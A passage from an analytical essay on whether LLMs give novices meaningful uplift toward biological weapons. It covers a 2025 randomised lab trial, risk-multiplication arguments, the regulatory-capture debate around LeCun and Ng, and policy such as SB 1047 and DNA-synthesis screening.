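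The research organisation Active Site ran a much larger trial from June to August 2025, published as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

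The participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, which resembles the work of building a virus from its genetic code. Nobody taught the participants techniques or told them which materials to choose, but they could try each task as often as they liked.

Four people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five without them (6.6%). The success rate with LLMs was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with anything from LLMs cutting the success rate by three quarters to LLMs more than doubling it. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds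 of success.

LLMs seemed to help more with individual steps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with LLMs succeeded, compared with 55.3% without (p = 0.059). People with LLMs also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they devised after seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that LLMs multiply the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no effect.

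Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single LLM. That makes sense for hand skills, which people often learn by watching others. Anybody can watch YouTube without an LLM. People with LLMs also lost confidence in them over the weeks, while people without them grew more convinced that they were at a disadvantage.

The trial is good evidence for LeCun and Ng's position on the models of mid-2025, which were tested without safety filters. These included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Far larger gains on written tests, such as those that Zhang and colleagues measured, did not carry over to finished laboratory work. But the results also show that laboratory work is less of a barrier than the two men suggested. Nine of 153 novices completed the core tasks within eight weeks without a teacher, and more than half of those who had only the internet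 learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

None of the nine had shown that they could make a weapon. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a single project.

A later look at the chat logs changes the explanation for some of the failures. In the DNA task, 56 people with LLMs had apparently ordered the right materials, but only 12 completed the task, which made hand skills look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND from November 2026, checked what participants had used in their last attempt. Only 29 had both the right components and a suitable method, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. The other 31 who had ordered materials were following a plan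 that could not work, and the models had often given them bad advice.

People who picked the right components may also have been better at laboratory work, so 41% is probably too high for the whole group. But better models can avoid giving wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, among other models, and a null result for o3 and Opus 4 is weak evidence about what novices could do with these newer models.

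### Multiplying the steps

In his Senate statement, Ng proposed turning such evidence into an estimate of risk by listing the steps that lead to a catastrophe, estimating the probability of each and multiplying those probabilities. In his example, a rogue AI wiping out humanity, he multiplied 1 in 1,000 by 1 in 100 twice to get 1 in 10 million. He gave no figures for biological weapons.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a would-be attacker has a 0.5 chance of getting a sound plan, a 0.02 chance of completing the laboratory work and a 0.1 chance of spreading the result effectively. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. The difficulty of the laboratory work keeps that chance low, but a chatbot that raises only the first figure, to 0.75, still increases the overall chance by half, to 0.0015.

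Ng's argument from Amdahl's law, made a week later, was about the effort a tool saves and not its effect on the chance of success. A tool that raises the chance of passing one step by half also raises the chance of overall success by half, however hard the other steps are. So a chatbot can matter even if laboratory work is the main barrier.

The calculation assumes, though, that the people the chatbot helps are as capable in the laboratory as those who could have planned alone, and they may well be less capable. Suppose that 50 of 100 attackers would have had a sound plan anyway, each with a 0.02 chance of succeeding in the laboratory. If the chatbot gives a sound plan to 25 more, each with a chance of only 0.004, the average for all 75 falls to about 0.0147. The overall risk is then 0.0011, an increase of 10% rather than 50%.

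Other assumptions raise the estimate. The same model might also help with the laboratory work. If it multiplied the chance of success there by 1.42, Active Site's central estimate, the total would rise from 0.0015 to about 0.0021. Attackers can also try again. Ten independent attempts with a 0.02 chance each give about an 18% chance of at least one success, though someone who cannot tell what went wrong may just repeat the mistake, as Aum seems to have done. The total is the chance for each person who tries, so the danger also depends on how many people try.

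Ng's method is therefore useful mainly because it shows which numbers are missing. Nobody has good estimates for most of them, and changing one guess tenfold can change the final answer tenfold.

### Cheap cures as an early warning

Ng also suggested that governments could tell biological weapons were becoming easier to make when drug companies started to produce many cures quickly and cheaply. These companies have far more money and expertise than terrorists, so AI should help them first.

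That is plausible for an attacker who wants to design a new organism. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and researchers confirmed that it works. In medicine, by contrast, Claude has already designed new proteins that bind to chosen targets, a common starting point for drugs, and laboratory tests have confirmed the binding.

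But the warning could come too late. A medicine needs years of clinical trials and a regulator's approval, while an attacker needs neither. If AI made both a medicine and a weapon easier to develop at the same time, the weapon could be ready long before the medicine. Counting promising drug candidates instead of finished cures would give an earlier warning.

But it would not help much with the people Amodei described to the Senate. A novice who wants to copy a known pathogen does not need to discover anything. The obstacle is learning methods that trained biologists already use. Drug companies have plenty of trained biologists, so AI could help novices a great deal without speeding up the discovery of medicines. Repeating Active Site's trial with each new generation of models would give a more direct warning within months.

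## Whether the warnings served companies that wanted regulation

LeCun and Ng both accused AI companies of stoking fear for commercial gain in the last days of October 2023, shortly before either man made his case about laboratory work. LeCun did so in a long post on X that named Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Tangermann, in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*, quotes him as writing that the three were doing "massive corporate lobbying" and "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". LeCun was addressing Hinton, Bengio and Russell, whom he accused of helping the lobbyists rather than of wanting the profits themselves. According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he told the professors that their "fear-mongering" gave corporate lobbyists ammunition.

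Ng made his accusation in an interview with the Australian Financial Review. TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* quotes him as saying that large companies that would rather not compete with open source were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He also said lobbyists had used that fear as a weapon. In his Senate statement five weeks later, Ng said licensing and burdensome reporting requirements would "pull up the ladder", and he accused non-profits of raising money to fight "phantoms they conjured".

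### Profit, motive and truth

The accusation combines three claims: that some AI companies would gain from regulation, that they warn of danger for that reason, and that the danger is therefore not real.

Some companies would probably gain from regulation. Large firms can absorb the cost of complying with strict rules more easily than start-ups can, Aswin Prabhakar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told TechNewsWorld. Open models also threatened companies that sold access to closed ones. A memo leaked in May 2023 and attributed to a Google researcher warned that open-source AI had been "quietly eating our lunch". That same month, Altman recommended a licensing system to the Senate. The California state senator Scott Wiener later called that approach overly invasive in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024).

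It is much harder to show that the companies issued their warnings to get that gain. That would take internal documents, or a pattern of companies dropping the warnings whenever the resulting rules would cost them money. In *Behind the Curtain* in July 2026, Axios reporters wrote that almost every AI leader they ask in private names a killer pathogen as the biggest worry. This is weak evidence of sincerity, because executives know that what they tell reporters in private can still shape coverage.

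Proof that companies had a selfish motive would not show that their warnings were false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a senator starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that chatbots are dangerous. A company would issue a warning with probability 0.9 if they were dangerous and 0.3 if they were not. The warning is three times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. Now suppose the company would profit so much from a warning that it would issue one with probability 0.9 either way. The senator should then stay at 10%. Such a warning is not evidence for or against the danger, so any reason to think the danger is smaller would have to come from studying the biology.

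Ng has accepted much of this. In a letter to his readers, *The Psychology of AI Doom* (Ng, 2024), he listed more incentives for spreading fear, such as selling services that help companies comply with new laws and impressing investors, who may reason that a technology that can destroy the world must be worth a lot. He also wrote that the motives behind any one person's actions "are hard to guess", and that arguments about substance matter most.

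### What Meta and Ng stood to gain

Meta had as much reason to want light rules as its rivals had to want strict ones. The Decoder suggested that Meta hoped to make its open models a kind of operating system for AI applications, like Google's Android on phones, and to earn money from services built on them.

That doesn't mean LeCun defended open models for Meta's sake. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that in 2026 he told an audience at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, that Meta's leaders had debated every week whether to open Llama 2. He said that he and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had argued vehemently for it before Zuckerberg agreed. This is his own account, but he has since left Meta and still holds the same view, so his job there cannot be the whole explanation. However, his start-up, AMI Labs, is a bet that LLMs will not lead to human-level intelligence,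 which gives him a new commercial reason to play down what they can do.

Start-ups like those that Ng's AI Fund finances often build on models that others have trained, so they would benefit from cheap open models and few legal duties. Ng disclosed his sympathies in his Halloween letter, writing that he is "strongly pro open source", but that statement does not mention his investments.

### Philanthropic money in Washington

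The press raised complaints similar to Ng's about non-profits. The Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon began a series in late 2023 on the influence of Open Philanthropy, according to *Catalogue of Politico Reports and Other Cited Articles*. The foundation was the main funder of AI safety work and of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. One target of such complaints was the Horizon Institute, which places fellows in government offices. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon received its initial $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy.

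Open Philanthropy also funded biosecurity research, announcing in a newsletter a grant to the MIT Media Lab for work led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt on detecting biological threats. Wiener later defended his bill by quoting Esvelt's warnings about AI.

Some effective altruists thought the coverage was unfair. In the online discussion *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, the original poster objected to the implication that the movement was extending "shadowy tendrils into government policy". One commenter accused Politico of a history of bad faith, but this is another argument about motive and does not show that the reporting was wrong. The same commenter saw a different problem, which was that some funders reportedly avoided paying for public campaigns to pause AI because they did not want to lose influence with AI companies.

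A foundation that sells no AI gains no market share from regulation, and the Examiner describes this one as run by a co-founder of Meta, so its involvement does not fit well with the claim that the warnings served Meta's rivals. A rich funder can still distort a debate by paying people who already share its concerns, so that lawmakers hear from them more often. That is a good reason to prefer published experiments, whose methods anyone can check, to expert opinion.

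### The executive order of October 2023

President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on the day Ng's interview appeared. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights and how they protected the weights, and hand over red-team test results. Those included tests of whether a model made it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

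For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about four months to reach the general threshold, and ten chips would reach the biological one in the same time. The biological threshold could therefore affect a university laboratory, while the general one affected only companies with enormous budgets.

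Ala Shaabana, co-founder of the Opentensor Foundation, which promotes open AI, told TechNewsWorld that the order would make companies get government approval for their training. The reporting rules required companies to provide information, but did not require approval, create a licence or ban the release of weights.

Ng told the Senate that judging risk by computing power, as the order did, was like regulating motors by their horsepower. He was right that computing power is a crude measure, and the order's separate biological threshold reflected that. But a larger motor only delivers more power, whereas training with more computing power has often given models abilities that smaller ones lacked. A reporting threshold also only has to pick out the models worth checking, not determine which are dangerous.

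President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a later order, Executive Order 14409, as focused mainly on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure and as continuing an approach that relies largely on voluntary testing.

### California's SB 1047

Wiener's bill, which he introduced in February 2024, went further than the federal order. The version that lawmakers passed, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and some expensive adaptations of them. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing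 or materially enabling a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other sources. If LeCun and Ng's first premise was correct and chatbots gave attackers no information that a search engine could not, developers would not have been liable for their chatbots' answers. They would still have had to pay for the audits and paperwork.

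Open-weight developers nevertheless had reason to worry. Their duties under the bill covered "derivatives" of a model, including some copies that other people had altered, and their tests had to allow for changes such as the removal of safeguards. Developers who publish a model's weights cannot watch for misuse or cut off a user, as a company running its own model can, so they might have decided that the only safe course was not to publish. Wiener had already amended the bill to ease this problem. TIME reported that the amended version treated heavily modified models as new ones, which limited the original developer's liability, and dropped the shutdown duty for models outside the developer's control.

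The bill would have covered few developers. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told TIME in June 2024 that no existing system met its criteria. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) puts the cost of training the whole Llama 2 series at about $6 million, or 6% of the bill's cost threshold. The bill would have affected small companies mainly through the large open models they build on.

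Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) supported the bill, calling it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. Its opponents included LeCun, Ng, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in Li's new company, told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. An industry coalition argued in a letter published by the trade association CCIA (2024) that the bill's impact went "far beyond" the largest technology companies.

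The AI companies' positions on SB 1047 are a rough test of the capture claim. If Altman and Amodei had warned of danger to get laws that would hurt open competitors, they should have welcomed the bill, but OpenAI opposed it. Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, reports that the company wanted Congress to regulate AI instead and warned that firms would leave California. Anthropic criticised an early version, then told the governor that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its drawbacks. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) adds that Elon Musk, who had his own AI company, supported the bill.

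This counts against the simple form of the accusation, at least for OpenAI. A defender of LeCun could reply that OpenAI wanted regulation only on its own terms, and its earlier support for licensing fits that reading. But if supporting a law and opposing one both count as signs of capture, nothing a company does could count against the accusation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. JURIST quotes his objection that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. But he wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

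Ng wrote "We won!" in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024) and thanked LeCun, the investor Marc Andreessen and others. He welcomed Newsom's veto as a defence of regulation based on evidence. But a law that answered Newsom's first objection would also have to cover smaller models, which could be worse for the start-ups Ng wanted to protect.

### How the uplift studies reached the lawmakers

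Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 asking him to put the bill aside. In the letter, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she said there is little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties or create harmful weapons. She cited Kapoor and colleagues and a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, but not RAND's experiment or OpenAI's.

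Both sources had drawn on the experiments. Kapoor and colleagues cite the RAND and OpenAI studies in a footnote as finding that language models do not significantly increase access to the information an attacker needs. They also say that incomplete risk studies are not necessarily flawed, but are insufficient to prove that open models add to the risk. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of the agency's report, cites RAND repeatedly and says flatly that no current model offers uplift over the internet. That treats an inconclusive result as a finding of no uplift. So Lofgren relied on secondhand accounts of the uplift studies, and one of them overstated the results.

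Her other arguments did not depend on them. She wrote that the science of testing models was too immature to base legal duties on, and that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for other people's misuse. She also claimed the bill would require kill switches that could destroy businesses built on open models. Wiener answered that the shutdown rule applied only to models in the developer's possession, and the bill's text supports him.

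Wiener's evidence on biology was no stronger than hers. He cited press reports in which experts said that models were improving fast, but no experiment with a control group. One expert who had tested a model said such tools had gone from "absolute crap a year ago to being quite good".

A working group advising California later found that evidence of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from novices using AI had grown since March 2025, according to a State Senate press release on SB 53, Wiener's next AI safety bill. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

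### Safeguards that cost the companies something

Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A month later, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it was training models to withhold detailed laboratory instructions from the general public, even when a request might be innocent. Automated monitors would block suspicious answers, and OpenAI could suspend accounts or, in the worst cases, notify the police. If a model became able to help novices make biological threats, the company might delay its release, limit who could use it or turn off features, "even if it disappoints users".

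These measures count somewhat against the capture claim. A company that wanted only to frighten lawmakers could have published warnings without making its product less useful to biologists who pay for it. But the measures also benefit the company commercially, by reducing the chance of a scandal or lawsuit and making its warnings more believable. If a law required them, they would also hurt competitors that release open models, because nobody can monitor or suspend people who run a model on their own computers. Judging the companies' motives from these measures would require knowing how much business the companies gave up.

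### The open letter of June 2026

In June 2026 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed an open letter to lawmakers, along with Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) gives the letter's text and lists all the signatories. They want companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to check every order for dangerous sequences, verify their customers and keep records. They call the evidence on present-day risk "genuinely mixed", but see a real possibility that AI will make lack of knowledge less of an obstacle for attackers than it has been.

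The capture theory explains this letter poorly. Its signatories ask for no rules on AI models, so their proposal would not hold back open ones. Meta signed alongside the rivals LeCun had accused. Sayash Kapoor, whose paper Lofgren had cited against SB 1047, also signed. LeCun and Ng are not among the signatories.

AI companies still have a commercial interest, since they benefit if lawmakers place the burden on somebody else. Some of the DNA companies that signed, such as Twist Bioscience, may also benefit, because many of the largest suppliers already screen orders and a legal duty would impose the same cost on competitors that do not. This could be a typical case of incumbents asking for regulation, but the rule might still be a good one.

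Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* that Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had introduced a bill in February to require such screening. Ng had called for stricter customer screening of this kind in 2023.

### LeCun and Ng in 2026

According to French Tech Journal, LeCun decided to leave Meta after Zuckerberg drew LeCun's research group into work on the company's short-term goals and there was talk of restricting what its researchers could publish. By the time he spoke at VivaTech, Meta had also pulled back from releasing its models openly, and Chinese laboratories led in open models.

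LeCun had not softened his views, and said that companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal". SB 1047, which Anthropic had cautiously supported, would have made some open releases legally risky but would not have banned them. He also compared people who want to block LLMs to the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire resisting the printing press, because he sees LLMs as a way to spread knowledge and not to create it. But the spread of existing knowledge is what worries people about bioweapons. He was also relaxed about security, saying that email had brought spam and scams and that people had fixed those. People could spend years fixing spam by trial and error because it did limited harm, but a contagious pathogen could kill many people in that time.

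Ng returned to the subject in a letter from spring 2026, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026). He wrote that the argument about human extinction had largely failed, and that campaigners were now testing which other messages, such as warnings about job losses, harm to children and damage to the environment, would turn the public against AI. He said he respected people with sincere fears, but again accused big AI companies of calling AI dangerous in order to block open-source competitors. He did not mention bioweapons.

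He also backed a White House proposal for a federal law that would override state laws limiting AI development. If Congress passed it, states could no longer enact laws like SB 1047, and open-weight developers would have to worry mainly about federal regulation.

To show how much harm such campaigns can do, Ng wrote that oil companies had spent years spreading fear of nuclear power, and that air pollution from other energy sources then caused millions of early deaths. But people know that nuclear power is safer than coal because researchers have counted the deaths from each, not because of the oil companies' motives.
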